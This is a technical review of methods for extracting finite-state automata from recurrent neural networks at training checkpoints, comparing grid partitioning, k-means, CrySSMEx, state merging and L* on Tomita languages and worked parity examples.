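# Extracting rules from recurrent neural networks during training to monitor what they learn

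## Recurrent networks, finite-state machines and the idea of extracting rules during training

Rule extraction from a recurrent neural network means building a small, readable machine that behaves like the network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. The readable machine is usually a finite automaton, a short list of states with fixed rules for moving between them. Most researchers build this machine once, after training, but some have built one repeatedly during training, which yields a record of the rules the network followed at each stage. Such a record could be used to monitor what a network is learning, early enough to stop or change the training.

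### The network and the automaton

At step t a recurrent network receives a symbol x_t and computes

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),  y_t = g(h_t).

The vector h_t is the hidden state, often a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, and y_t is the output. The functions f and g depend on the network's weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. An epoch is one pass through those examples, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Within a checkpoint, f and g are fixed, so the hidden state must hold everything the network retains about earlier symbols.

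A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one start state, exactly one next state for each state and symbol, and an output at each state. When the only outputs are "accept" and "reject", the automaton's language is the set of strings it accepts. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006), a doctoral thesis that surveys the field, defines the network and the automaton with the same six parts: inputs, outputs, states, a start state, a transition function and an output function. The important difference is that the network's states are points in a continuous space rather than members of a finite set.

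The streaming parity task makes a convenient example. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and after each symbol the correct output is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Two states are enough. A 1 moves the automaton from one state to the other, and a 0 leaves it where it is. On the string 1101 it runs like this:

| Symbol read | State afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Even | 0 |
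| 1 | Odd | 1 |
| 1 | Even | 0 |
| 0 | Even | 0 |
| 1 | Odd | 1 |

A recurrent network that solves the same task has no state labelled "even". The strings 0, 11 and 1010 all contain an even number of 1s, yet they may leave the network at three different points in its hidden space. If two strings do lead to exactly the same point, any continuation produces the same outputs for both, as van Rossem and Saxe (2025) point out in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. The two strings then share a state in the strict sense. Most networks can't be expected to map strings to exactly the same point, so extraction methods usually rely on a partition, a division of the hidden space into regions, and treat each region as one state. This approximation causes much of the difficulty in extracting rules.

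### Minimisation and the Tomita languages

An automaton can have more states than its behaviour requires. For example, a parity machine could have four states, numbered 0 to 3, and count the 1s in a string, returning to state 0 after every fourth 1. If the states output 0, 1, 0 and 1 respectively, the machine gives the same output as the two-state machine on every string. States 0 and 2 are redundant copies of each other because they have no distinguishing string, which is a continuation on which their outputs differ.

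Minimisation finds and merges such copies. It first groups the states by output, here {0, 2} and {1, 3}. It then checks whether each symbol sends all the members of a group to the same group, and splits any group where it doesn't. In the example, a 1 moves both members of each group into the other, and a 0 leaves every state unchanged. Neither group splits, so the two groups are the two states of the parity automaton.

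The smallest automaton for a given behaviour is unique apart from the names of its states, which makes minimisation useful for comparing extracted machines. Two machines that look quite different behave identically if they shrink to the same one. For example, the machine that Van Rossem and Saxe extracted from their parity network at the end of training had far more than two states, but Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard minimisation method, reduced it to the two-state automaton above. However, minimisation discards any trace of how the network spread out its hidden states, so the numbers of states before and after minimisation are separate measurements.

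Researchers wanted a small range of tasks rather than parity alone, and most have used the seven languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that Tomita proposed in 1982. The table follows the definitions in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) and adds the number of states in the smallest automaton for each language. If a language has strings that cannot be accepted however they are continued, the count includes the state that permanently rejects them.

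| Language | Accepted strings | States |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | an even run of 0s follows every odd run of 1s | 5 |
| Tomita 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| Tomita 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| Tomita 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any block possibly empty | 5 |

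The definitions vary a little between papers. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe Tomita 4 as rejecting strings with more than three 0s in a row. Taken literally, this definition accepts 000 and requires a fifth state. They also give the automaton four states, so loose wording seems the most likely explanation, but anyone comparing results across papers should check which definition each one uses.

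These languages are useful because the correct automaton is known in advance, so a researcher can immediately check whether an extracted machine is right. They also differ in difficulty. Tomita 5 amounts to two parity tasks done in parallel, and changing any one symbol of an accepted string makes it unacceptable. Wang and colleagues' networks needed more than 600 epochs to learn Tomita 5, compared with a few dozen for Tomita 3.

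### Fidelity and accuracy

The accuracy and fidelity of an extracted machine are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how often the machine gives the right answer for the task, while fidelity is how closely it reproduces the network's outputs, mistakes included.

Suppose a half-trained parity network answers correctly up to the third 1 and then always outputs "odd". It classifies 1101 correctly but fails on 1111, which has an even number of 1s. A faithful machine for this network has four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more 1s, and it also fails on 1111. The two-state parity automaton does not describe this network, because it computes parity correctly for every string.

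An extracted machine can be more accurate than the network it came from. Wang and colleagues trained networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols, then tested both the networks and their extracted machines on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols. For Tomita 4, a network trained for 10 epochs made 28,179 errors and its extracted machine made none. Since every answer is either "accept" or "reject", the machine must have disagreed with the network on exactly those 28,179 strings, so its fidelity, the share of strings on which the two agreed, was about 72 per cent. For Tomita 3, a network trained for 30 epochs made 45 errors and one trained for 40 epochs made 1,037, but both extracted machines had a perfect score, so monitoring only the machines would not have revealed the difference.

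The way Wang and colleagues built their machines is probably part of the cause. They clustered the hidden states, counted the moves from cluster to cluster, and kept only the most frequent move for each cluster and symbol. This discards a network's occasional stray moves. Giles and colleagues also found that extracted machines often outperform their networks, which they attribute to small errors that build up as a network processes a long string. An automaton doesn't accumulate such errors, because each step puts it exactly in one of its states.

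Giles and colleagues welcomed this because they wanted to recover an unknown language from examples, and the network was a tool for doing so. Monitoring a network requires fidelity instead, because an extracted machine that corrects the network's mistakes hides them. Jacobsson similarly says that accuracy suits people who want a model of the task, while fidelity suits people who want to explain or check the network. By 2006, however, the survey had found no study that tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Researchers had mostly worked with networks that had already learned their task, for which the two measures are nearly equal. The measures can differ widely during training, since the network still gets many answers wrong at most checkpoints.

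### From clusters to transitions

The idea of extracting rules grew out of attempts to see what hidden states represent. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with only three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. Each letter occurred at two places in the grammar with different successors, so the current letter alone was not enough to determine which letters could follow. After training on 60,000 strings, the network correctly classified all 70,000 random strings in a test set as grammatical or ungrammatical; 0.3 per cent were grammatical. They then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis on the hidden states, which joins the most similar vectors into groups and those groups into larger ones, and found that the groups matched the nodes of the grammar.

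They also reported that networks with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same tests without forming groups that matched the nodes. These networks tended to keep extra information about the path a string had taken to a node. A network can therefore behave exactly like a small automaton even when the arrangement of its hidden states doesn't resemble one.

In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland also clustered the hidden states of a network learning a reduced version of the grammar at epochs 0, 100 and 700. At epoch 100 the states grouped by letter, and the network made almost the same prediction after the first S in the grammar as after the second, although different letters could follow them. By epoch 700 the states for the two S's had separated, and the second S was grouped with the second V, which could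 also end a string. Later in training, networks learned to use finer details of the path. But even at epoch 0, before any training, the states clustered by letter and, within each letter, by what had come before, so someone monitoring training can't treat such structure as evidence of learning.

Elman (1990) applied the method to a network with 150 hidden units that predicted the next word in simple sentences. The clusters separated nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones. Elman also pointed out the method's weakness, which is that the clustered vectors are snapshots, so "the temporal relationship between states is lost".

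For example, a network that solves parity might have two tidy clusters of hidden states, one for each output, and a network that only detects whether the last symbol was a 1 might have two equally tidy clusters with the same outputs. The networks differ in their transitions. In the parity network, a 1 switches clusters and a 0 keeps the network in the same cluster, while in the other network a 1 always leads to one cluster and a 0 to the other. On 1101, the parity network outputs 1, 0, 0, 1 and the other outputs 1, 1, 0, 1. According to Jacobsson, early researchers could avoid this problem because they knew the grammar behind their training strings and used it to label the clusters. Where the clusters did not match the grammar, they had no way to recover the order.

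Extraction solved this problem by recording which region of hidden space follows each region when the network reads each symbol, so a researcher could interpret the network without already knowing the automaton it was meant to learn. In 1991 Giles and colleagues did this with a procedure called dynamic state partitioning. They applied it both during and after training to obtain the network's "current conception" of the automaton. They tested it on a language that a program had generated at random and that they had not looked at. Of four networks trained on 1,000 strings, three finished learning, and two of these yielded the same ten-state machine, which was correct.

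### Three meanings of "extraction during training"

The phrase covers three practices, and they give a monitor rather different things.

Repeated extraction from checkpoints does not affect training, which is desirable in a monitoring method. The researcher saves the weights at intervals, builds a finite-state machine from each copy and compares the results. Giles and colleagues worked this way, as did van Rossem and Saxe, who extracted an automaton at every epoch.

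Other researchers build discrete states into the learning process. DOLCE, a system by Das and Mozer, pulls hidden states towards a limited set of points during training. Jacobsson notes that when such training succeeds, converting the network into an automaton is trivial. The automaton should also be more faithful to the network, because the network's states are already close to discrete. But this training alters the network to make it readable, so the findings may not apply to networks trained in the ordinary way.

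A third practice feeds the extracted rules back into training. Jacobsson describes methods of rule refinement that put rules into a network, train it, and extract improved rules. The thesis also proposes debugging a network by marking the states of the extracted machine that take part in errors, then updating the weights only in the situations those states cover. An unfaithful machine does more harm here than when the rules are only used to observe training. If the machine is right where the network is wrong, it contains no faulty states to mark, and training skips the cases that need work.

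### What a monitor could learn beyond the loss

The loss is an average over many examples, so the parity network that sticks after the third 1 can have the same loss as a network that goes wrong in some other way. A faithful automaton for each network would show which rule that network follows and identify a string it gets wrong, such as 1111. The automaton would also cover strings of any length, whereas the training loss reflects only the lengths in the training data.

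An extracted automaton can also change while the loss stays constant. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, the extracted states began to merge only once the training loss had reached zero, and the merging turned a network that had fitted short strings into one that handled strings of any length. A separate test on longer strings would also have revealed the improvement, but the automaton shows what changed inside the network and gives a reason to expect the new behaviour to hold beyond the longest string tested.

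Rules extracted during training do not necessarily give advance warning that a network is about to improve. On Tomita 5, Wang and colleagues' networks made roughly 7,950 errors on the long test strings after 600, 610, 620 and 630 epochs of training, and none after 640. The extracted machines made 8,035 errors at each of the first four points and none at the fifth, so by this measure they improved at the same point as the networks.

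## Extracting a machine from a single checkpoint

Most extraction methods follow the four steps that Giles and colleagues set out in 1991: divide the hidden space into regions, run the network on strings to find the regions it visits, record which region follows which on each symbol, and minimise the resulting automaton. The methods differ mainly in how they draw the regions. One network can yield several machines depending on the method and its settings, so anyone comparing checkpoints needs to know which differences come from the network and which from the extraction.

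### A worked example

Suppose an invented parity network has two hidden units with values between 0 and 1. The first unit also serves as the output, and a value above 0.5 means "odd". Cutting each unit's range in half gives four cells. The network starts at (0.1, 0.2), moves to (0.9, 0.3) after a 1, and moves to (0.45, 0.6) after another 1. A third 1 takes it back to (0.9, 0.3), and a 0 always leaves it where it is. The extracted machine has one state for each cell the network visits:

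| State | Hidden state | Cell | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | (0.1, 0.2) | low, low | 0 | A | B |
| B | (0.9, 0.3) | high, low | 1 | B | C |
| C | (0.45, 0.6) | low, high | 0 | C | B |

No string leads to the fourth cell, where both units are high, so it doesn't become a state. Minimisation groups A with C, because both output 0, and puts B in its own group. Reading a 1 moves both A and C to B, and reading a 0 keeps each of them in their group. A and C therefore merge, leaving the two-state parity automaton.

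The number of states before minimisation depends on where the cuts fall. If a little more training moved C from (0.45, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.45), C would share a cell with A. The count before minimisation would drop from three to two even though the network's outputs had not changed, while the minimised count would stay at two.

Minimisation can't repair a cell that contains two hidden states with different futures. Suppose the half-trained network that counts correctly up to the third 1 and then always outputs "odd" has the same first three hidden states as above, but the third 1 leads to (0.8, 0.4) and further 1s leave it there. With the same four cells, (0.8, 0.4) falls in B. The search has already recorded that a 1 leads from B to C, so it doesn't follow this point and returns the same three-state machine as before. That machine minimises to perfect parity, but the network gets 1111 wrong.

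Three intervals per unit would solve the problem, because a cut at one third separates 0.3 from 0.4. The search would then return the faithful four-state machine from the previous section. This "stuck network" is also a useful test for the other methods.

### Equal intervals with breadth-first search

The example uses dynamic state partitioning, the procedure of Giles and colleagues. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe it as a search:

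1. Divide the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals, which gives q^N cells.
2. Make the cell of the starting hidden state the start state. Mark any state as accepting if the output unit is above 0.5.
3. From that hidden state, feed the network each symbol in turn. If the next hidden state falls in a new cell, add a state. If it falls in a cell the search has already visited, record the transition and follow that branch no further.
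4. Do the same for every new state, taking the shortest strings first, until every state has a transition for every symbol. Then minimise.

The search lets the first hidden state to reach a cell represent the whole cell and explores only from that state, which is why it missed the stuck network's mistake. The order in which it tries the symbols can also affect the extracted machine by changing which hidden state arrives first, although Omlin and Giles say that minimisation usually removes the difference.

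The number of cells grows quickly with the number of hidden units. Four units with four intervals each give 256 cells, while 100 units with two intervals each give about 1.3 × 10^30. The search visits only a small part of a large grid, and on small networks it finishes easily. In Omlin and Giles's illustration, with two units and three intervals, it reached six of the nine cells.

On larger networks, even the visited cells are too many to explore. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried the method with q = 2 on gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, a common design in which gates control how much of the hidden state each symbol changes. The networks had hidden sizes of 50 to 500 and had learned languages that need only ten states. The search had not finished after 1,000 seconds. The partial machines often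 had more than 60,000 states but lacked transitions needed to process almost every string of 1,000 symbols.

The researcher also has to choose q. Omlin and Giles try q = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and keep the first machine that classifies the whole training set correctly. They tested this rule on a random ten-state language, with 25 networks for each of five training sets. With 300 training strings, the networks misclassified 25.9 per cent of random strings of 1,000 symbols. The selected machines misclassified 12.4 per cent, and the other machines that fitted the training set misclassified 24.9 per cent. With only 50 training strings, the selected machines were no better than the others.

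This rule selects a machine for its accuracy on the training labels, but monitoring requires fidelity to the network. On the stuck network, q = 2 gives the parity automaton, which fits every correctly labelled training string, so the rule would stop there. A monitor should instead compare the machine with the network's own outputs. The machine extracted with q = 2 would then fail on 1111, and the one extracted with q = 3 would pass.

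Choosing q afresh at each checkpoint creates another problem, because a larger q can produce more states from the same network. Giles and colleagues found that, until a network had learned its language, a larger q could produce more states even after minimisation. A fair comparison therefore needs the same value of q, or the same few values, at every checkpoint. The order of symbols and the rule for accepting states should also stay the same. Half-trained networks are harder to partition with a grid, since Omlin and Giles found well-separated clusters mainly in networks that had learned their language well.

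### Clustering with k-means

K-means clustering replaces the grid with K regions, regardless of how many hidden units the network has. It places K centres in the hidden space, assigns each observed hidden state to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of the states assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Wang and colleagues then keep the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol.

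Because of the vote, the extracted machine can depend on which strings supply the hidden states. Suppose K = 3 for the stuck network. Its two "odd" points, (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.4), are close together and share a cluster. Reading a 1 moves the network out of this cluster from one point but keeps it inside from the other. Over all 128 strings of seven symbols, a 1 leads out of the cluster 120 times and stays inside it 102 times, so the vote produces the parity automaton. Over all 256 strings of eight symbols, the counts are 247 and 303, so the vote produces a machine that outputs "odd" at every step from the first 1 onward. Neither machine describes the network. With K = 4, each point has its own cluster and the machine is correct.

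Wang and colleagues' experiments also support choosing a large K. They trained ten networks on each Tomita language, each with a different random starting hidden state, and extracted a machine from each network with every K from 3 to 15, making 130 extractions per language. The share of correct machines ranged from 50 per cent for Tomita 3 to 100 per cent for Tomita 1, and averaged 75 per cent. For most languages, K below 8 gave inaccurate machines that varied a lot between networks. Larger values mostly created small extra clusters for outlying points, which minimisation then removed.

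Some of the extra states that survived minimisation came instead from the training data, in which every string had at least three symbols. Wang and colleagues' machines for Tomita 3, 4 and 7 reproduced both the language and this minimum length, so they had six, five and seven states, instead of the five, four and five that the languages need. A monitor that checked for the textbook number of states would have classified these networks as not having finished learning.

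Repeating k-means takes fairly little compute, since the researcher only has to run the network on a fixed set of strings and cluster the results. K, the strings and the random seed for the starting centres should stay the same at every checkpoint. Recording how many transitions the vote discards would also help. In the example with seven symbols, it discards 46 per cent of the cluster's transitions on a 1, a clear sign that the machine is unreliable. On a half-trained network this figure may be high for many clusters, and the minimised machine alone would not show it.

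### Refining a coarse machine with CrySSMEx

Both the grid and k-means require the researcher to fix the number of regions before seeing the machine. Jacobsson's thesis presents CrySSMEx (the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), which avoids this. It takes a sample of the network's steps, each consisting of a hidden state, a symbol, an output and the next hidden state. It starts with the whole hidden space as a single region and splits regions only where the sample shows they are too coarse.

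On the stuck network, CrySSMEx would work roughly as follows. The single region contains points with different outputs, so the algorithm splits it into an "even" region and an "odd" region. A 1 from the odd region sometimes leads to the even region and sometimes doesn't, so the algorithm splits the odd region too. A 1 from the even region can now lead to either of the two odd regions, so the algorithm splits the even region as well. Each of the four regions then has exactly one next region for each symbol, and the algorithm stops. It also merges equivalent regions along the way.

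Its intermediate machines have probabilities on their transitions. If the sample consisted of all strings of eight symbols, a 1 in the odd region of the two-region machine would lead to "even" 45 per cent of the time and to "odd" 55 per cent. K-means with a majority vote would keep only the transition to "odd". Keeping both probabilities makes it obvious that the description is still incomplete.

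CrySSMEx has no parameters to tune and no random steps, which is an advantage when extracting from a series of checkpoints. The sample of strings still affects the result, so it should stay the same throughout. Jacobsson reports that extraction is easy when the network behaves like a finite automaton, feasible when it has many hidden units, and approximate when its dynamics are chaotic. Extraction from a half-trained network may never produce a machine in which every transition is certain. The researcher then has to stop after some number of splits, and should use the same limit at every checkpoint. The amount of computation will vary with the number of splits required.

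### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, build a tree from a set of strings, with one state for every prefix, instead of dividing the hidden space. The string 110, for example, contributes states for the empty string, 1, 11 and 110. Each state stores the network's output and hidden state after that prefix. The tree reproduces the network's outputs on these strings but cannot handle any others.

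The state-merging algorithm then goes through pairs of states and merges two of them if they meet both of these conditions:

- The network gives the same output, accept or reject, at both states.
- The cosine similarity of their hidden states is greater than 1 − κ.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions are identical. When two states merge, the new state keeps the transitions of both, which creates loops and lets the machine process new strings. The last step is to minimise the machine. The method does not require choosing the number of states, but the tolerance κ has a large effect.

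Merrill and Tsilivis used κ = 0.01 by default. On Tomita 2 this gave a correct machine with many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to the right size. With κ = 0.5 the algorithm merged too many states, and the resulting machine accepted only the empty string.

A small change in κ can make the extracted machine wrong, as the stuck network shows. Its two odd points have a cosine similarity of 0.98995, and its two even points 0.984. At κ = 0.01 neither pair merges, and the machine has the correct four states. At κ = 0.02 both pairs merge, and the merged odd state has two next states on a 1, one even and one odd. Merrill and Tsilivis note that merging can produce such a nondeterministic automaton, which accepts a string if any of its possible paths ends in an accepting state. Here it accepts every string that contains a 1, including 11, which the network rejects. Requiring merged states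 to have equal outputs is therefore not enough to preserve the network's answers when a merger leaves a symbol with two possible next states.

A small κ has a theoretical justification. As the weights of a simple recurrent network grow, its hidden units tend to saturate, approaching −1 or 1. If two fully saturated hidden states with 100 units differ in one unit, their cosine similarity is 0.98. A κ of 0.01 keeps them separate and leaves some room for units that are not quite saturated. This argument is weakest early in training, when the units may be far from saturated, but those are the checkpoints where it is most needed for monitoring.

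In their main test, Merrill and Tsilivis built each tree from 300 strings of ten symbols and repeated the extraction with five random samples. The algorithm found the correct automaton in every attempt for Tomita 1 to 6 and in three of five attempts for Tomita 7. Their own version of k-means, with K = 20, also succeeded on Tomita 1 to 6 but agreed with the network on only 57 per cent of test strings for Tomita 7. They leave out the state that permanently rejects a string, so their state counts for some languages are one lower than those in the table of Tomita languages above.

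Repeating this method takes little computation for small alphabets. Three hundred strings of ten symbols give at most 3,001 tree states, or about 4.5 million pairs to compare, and usually far fewer because many strings share prefixes. The strings, κ and the order of comparison should stay fixed, since a different order can lead to different mergers. Merrill and Tsilivis needed more strings to extract the right machine from a network after 2 epochs than after 20, although both versions had perfect accuracy. A sample large enough for the final checkpoint may therefore be too small for an early one, which could make the early network look more complicated than it is.

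#### Inputs that are numbers

The methods so far assume a small set of input symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) adapts state merging to networks that read real numbers. It extracts lattice automata, in which a transition covers a range of inputs instead of a single symbol. The researcher first divides the inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The algorithm then builds a tree in which each state has at most one branch per class, and for each state it stores a box around all the network's hidden states that reach it. Finally, it merges states with the same output if the centres of their boxes have a high enough cosine similarity.

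Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita languages and on seven versions in which numbers between −10 and 10 replace the two symbols. The extracted machines agreed with the networks on every test string for all fourteen languages and had the same numbers of states as in Merrill and Tsilivis's results. Each extraction took a few seconds. But all the networks had at least 99.89 per cent accuracy, so the results don't show how well the method works on a half-trained network.

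The method may well have trouble with a network that has not yet learned to treat all positive numbers alike. Such a network might accept a sequence that begins with 0.1 and reject a similar one that begins with 9. If both sequences follow the same path through the tree, the tree can't represent the difference. Slimi and colleagues recommend a finer division of the inputs in such cases. For a series of checkpoints, it would be better to choose a fine division at the start and keep it, because otherwise the transitions would mean different things at different checkpoints.

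### Learning the machine by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues use the network to answer queries from L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton. The source of the answers is called the teacher, and it must handle two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a complete automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string on which the automaton is wrong.

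L* keeps a table of prefixes and suffixes. If two prefixes give different answers when followed by the same suffix, they must lead to different states. Once the table determines a next state for every state and symbol, L* proposes the smallest automaton that fits the table. A counterexample adds a new suffix to the table, which requires at least one more state, and L* repeats the process.

Membership queries are easy for a network: the researcher runs it on the string and reads the output. Equivalence queries are difficult because the network has infinitely many possible hidden states. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton, which they obtain by dividing the hidden space and searching it as Omlin and Giles do. They explore this automaton and the L* proposal side by side. When the two disagree, they run the network on the strings concerned:

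- If the L* proposal is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L* revises its table.
- If the rough automaton is wrong, one of its regions contains hidden states that behave differently. A support vector machine, a classifier that puts the widest possible margin between two groups, splits that region in two.

The division begins with a single region and, after a larger first split, grows by one region at a time, so having many hidden units doesn't produce a huge number of regions. Every counterexample is a string for which the network and the proposed automaton give different outputs, so every state in the final machine reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. Grids and clustering can't guarantee this. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

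The stuck network shows how extraction can miss a mistake. After five membership queries, L* proposes the parity automaton. The first split separates the starting point (0.1, 0.2) from (0.9, 0.3) by cutting each unit's range halfway between them, at 0.5 and 0.25. The two odd points still share a region, and the parity automaton matches the network at every point the search checks. The procedure therefore accepts that automaton and stops without detecting the mistake on 1111.

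Weiss and colleagues knew that their method could stop too early, and added safeguards. The first split normally divides the space along ten dimensions, and the teacher checks one known accepted string and one known rejected string at every equivalence query. In some experiments in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) also test 100 random strings of up to ten symbols before accepting a machine. Nearly a fifth of such strings would expose the stuck network, so this check would almost certainly catch it. When they removed the random strings and reduced the first split to one dimension, the method usually accepted the first proposal. For languages with ten states, it typically returned a machine with about two states that agreed with the network only slightly more often than chance.

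#### Mistakes in networks that looked perfect

The search for counterexamples can also reveal errors that a test set misses. Weiss and colleagues trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, another gated design, to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

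Three other networks had similar hidden faults:

- A GRU network learned to recognise balanced parentheses from about 44,700 strings, with perfect accuracy on all of them. L* proposed machines that handled deeper and deeper nesting, until the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.
- An LSTM network learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5.
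- A GRU network learned to recognise simple lists in square brackets. It accepted several lists with no closing bracket.

The LSTM with the digits and the GRU with the lists both had perfect accuracy on test sets of 2,000 strings. The tests missed the faults because they used the same kinds of string as the training data. The search found them by following the network's hidden states to strings that nobody had thought to include. The digits case also shows why a monitor should not stop at the first plausible machine. With a time limit of one minute, the extraction would have returned the correct automaton even though the network was faulty.

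#### L* on a half-trained network

L* tries to represent every mistake the network makes, so a network with many irregular mistakes can lead to an enormous machine. For the email network, L* proposed a machine with 134 states after 178 seconds, then ran out of time on the next revision. That machine's answers on the training set were close to random. L* reached 118 states in 400 seconds for the digits, and 441 states for the lists. Both of these machines agreed with their networks on all the training strings.

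Weiss and colleagues trained 40 networks imperfectly on languages with ten states and ten symbols, then ran L* on each with time limits between 50 and 1,000 seconds. The longer limits improved the extracted machines only slightly. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but with the longest limit, L* spent at least 314 seconds on a single revision of its table. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a more efficient variant of L* could help.

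If extraction suddenly fails to finish, that may be informative for a monitor, because it suggests that the network's behaviour has no small description. The number of states at the time limit is much less informative because it depends partly on the speed of the computer. A limit on the number of queries would be fairer than a limit in seconds. The first split, the starting examples and the number and length of the random strings should also stay the same across checkpoints.

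### How the methods compare

The extended version by Weiss and colleagues tests three of the methods on the same networks, which makes it the most useful guide to how much computation they need. Each row of the table averages results from ten networks trained on random languages with three symbols. The percentages show how often the extracted machine agrees with the network on strings of 1,000 symbols. L* was limited to 30 seconds and the grid to 500.

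| Network | L* | Grid with q = 2 | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, hidden size 50, 5-state languages | 5 s, 5 states, 100% | 102 s, 21,359 states, 100% | 22 s, 5 states, 100% |
| LSTM, hidden size 50, 5-state languages | 7 s, 11 states, 100% | 100 s, 16,868 states, 100% | 49 s, 4.5 states, 85% |
| LSTM, hidden size 500, 10-state languages | 16 s, 10 states, 100% | 503 s, 64,720 states, no complete paths | 251 s, 12 states, 89% |
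| LSTM, hidden size 50, 10-state languages | 31 s, 68 states, 88% | 435 s, 77,538 states, 94% of the 31% it could process | 53 s, 6 states, 67% |

The networks in the last row had learned their languages imperfectly, with an average accuracy of 91 per cent, so they are the most similar to networks that would be monitored during training. L* and k-means agreed with these networks less often than with those in any other row, and the grid could process only 31 per cent of the strings. L* produced machines nearly seven times larger than the languages required, while k-means produced machines that were too small and disagreed with the network a third of the time. At these speeds, 100 checkpoints would take about 52 minutes with L*, an hour and a half with k-means, and 12 hours with the grid.

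An earlier paper, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), varied the type of network instead of the extraction method. It applied k-means to five designs, again with 130 extractions for each design and language. On the easier Tomita languages, every design yielded some correct machines. On Tomita 5 and 6, only second-order networks, which multiply each hidden unit by each input, and a related design that approximates this yielded any. Simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs never yielded the correct automaton for these two languages, although all of them had learned their training sets perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that gated networks may not separate different states by distance, which would make k-means fail.

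Later results suggest this may not be a general limit. In the same year, Weiss and colleagues used L* to extract the correct automaton from GRU networks for all seven Tomita languages, in under two seconds each. Merrill and Tsilivis then used k-means itself to extract the correct machines for Tomita 5 and 6 from simple recurrent networks. They used K = 20, whereas the 2018 comparison stopped at 15, but they also trained on much longer strings and gave the network the right answer after every symbol instead of only at the end. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most. A failed extraction may therefore be due more to the method, its settings or the training than to the network not having learned the rule.

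## Training the network to form discrete states as it learns

Extraction methods leave the network unchanged and look for regions of its hidden space that behave like states. Some researchers have instead changed the network so that discrete states form while it learns, which lets them read off the state machine without choosing a partition afterwards. They also did this to correct a fault of ordinary recurrent networks, whose hidden states drift on strings longer than those in the training set.

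### Drift on long strings

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, trained second-order networks with four or five hidden units on four of the Tomita languages and on a simple vending machine. Each network learned from a set of 100 to 300 short strings. During training, the hidden states gathered into clusters, and each symbol moved the network from one cluster to another. One network learned Tomita 4 from strings of up to 15 symbols. On strings of up to 50 symbols, its hidden states left their clusters after about the length of the training strings, and the clusters merged until they were indistinguishable. This happened in 14 of 15 trained networks.

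A network can succeed on short strings and fail on long ones. Suppose a hidden unit should stay at 0.9 while the network reads 0s, and a value above 0.5 means "odd". The unit starts at 0.89, an error of 0.01, and each 0 makes the error 10 per cent larger. After 15 symbols the error is still a harmless 0.04. After 39 it exceeds 0.4, so the unit falls below 0.5 and the network wrongly changes its answer. With slightly different weights, each step might instead shrink the error by 10 per cent, and the unit would settle back at 0.9 however long the string was. Both sets of weights give the right answers on strings of 15 symbols, so their training losses are almost the same.

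Drift also complicates extraction. A machine extracted from short strings doesn't drift, so it will disagree with the network on long ones, and this disagreement can't be predicted from the short strings.

### Rounding the hidden state

Rounding every hidden unit after each symbol would keep small errors from building up, but a network that does this is hard to train.

Rounding only after training doesn't work well, because the clusters may lie far from the rounded values. When Zeng and colleagues rounded the units of their trained Tomita 4 network, its accuracy on its own training set fell from 100 to 85 per cent, and it did even worse on longer strings. In the stuck network from the previous section, the two "odd" points, (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.4), both round to (1, 0), so a rounded version would treat one 1 and three 1s alike.

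Rounding during training breaks ordinary gradient descent, which relies on how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Suppose a unit has the value 0.47, which rounds down. A small change in a weight moves it to 0.48, which also rounds down, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. If the value crosses 0.5, the loss can jump, and the gradient is undefined at that point. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to change the weights to reduce the loss.

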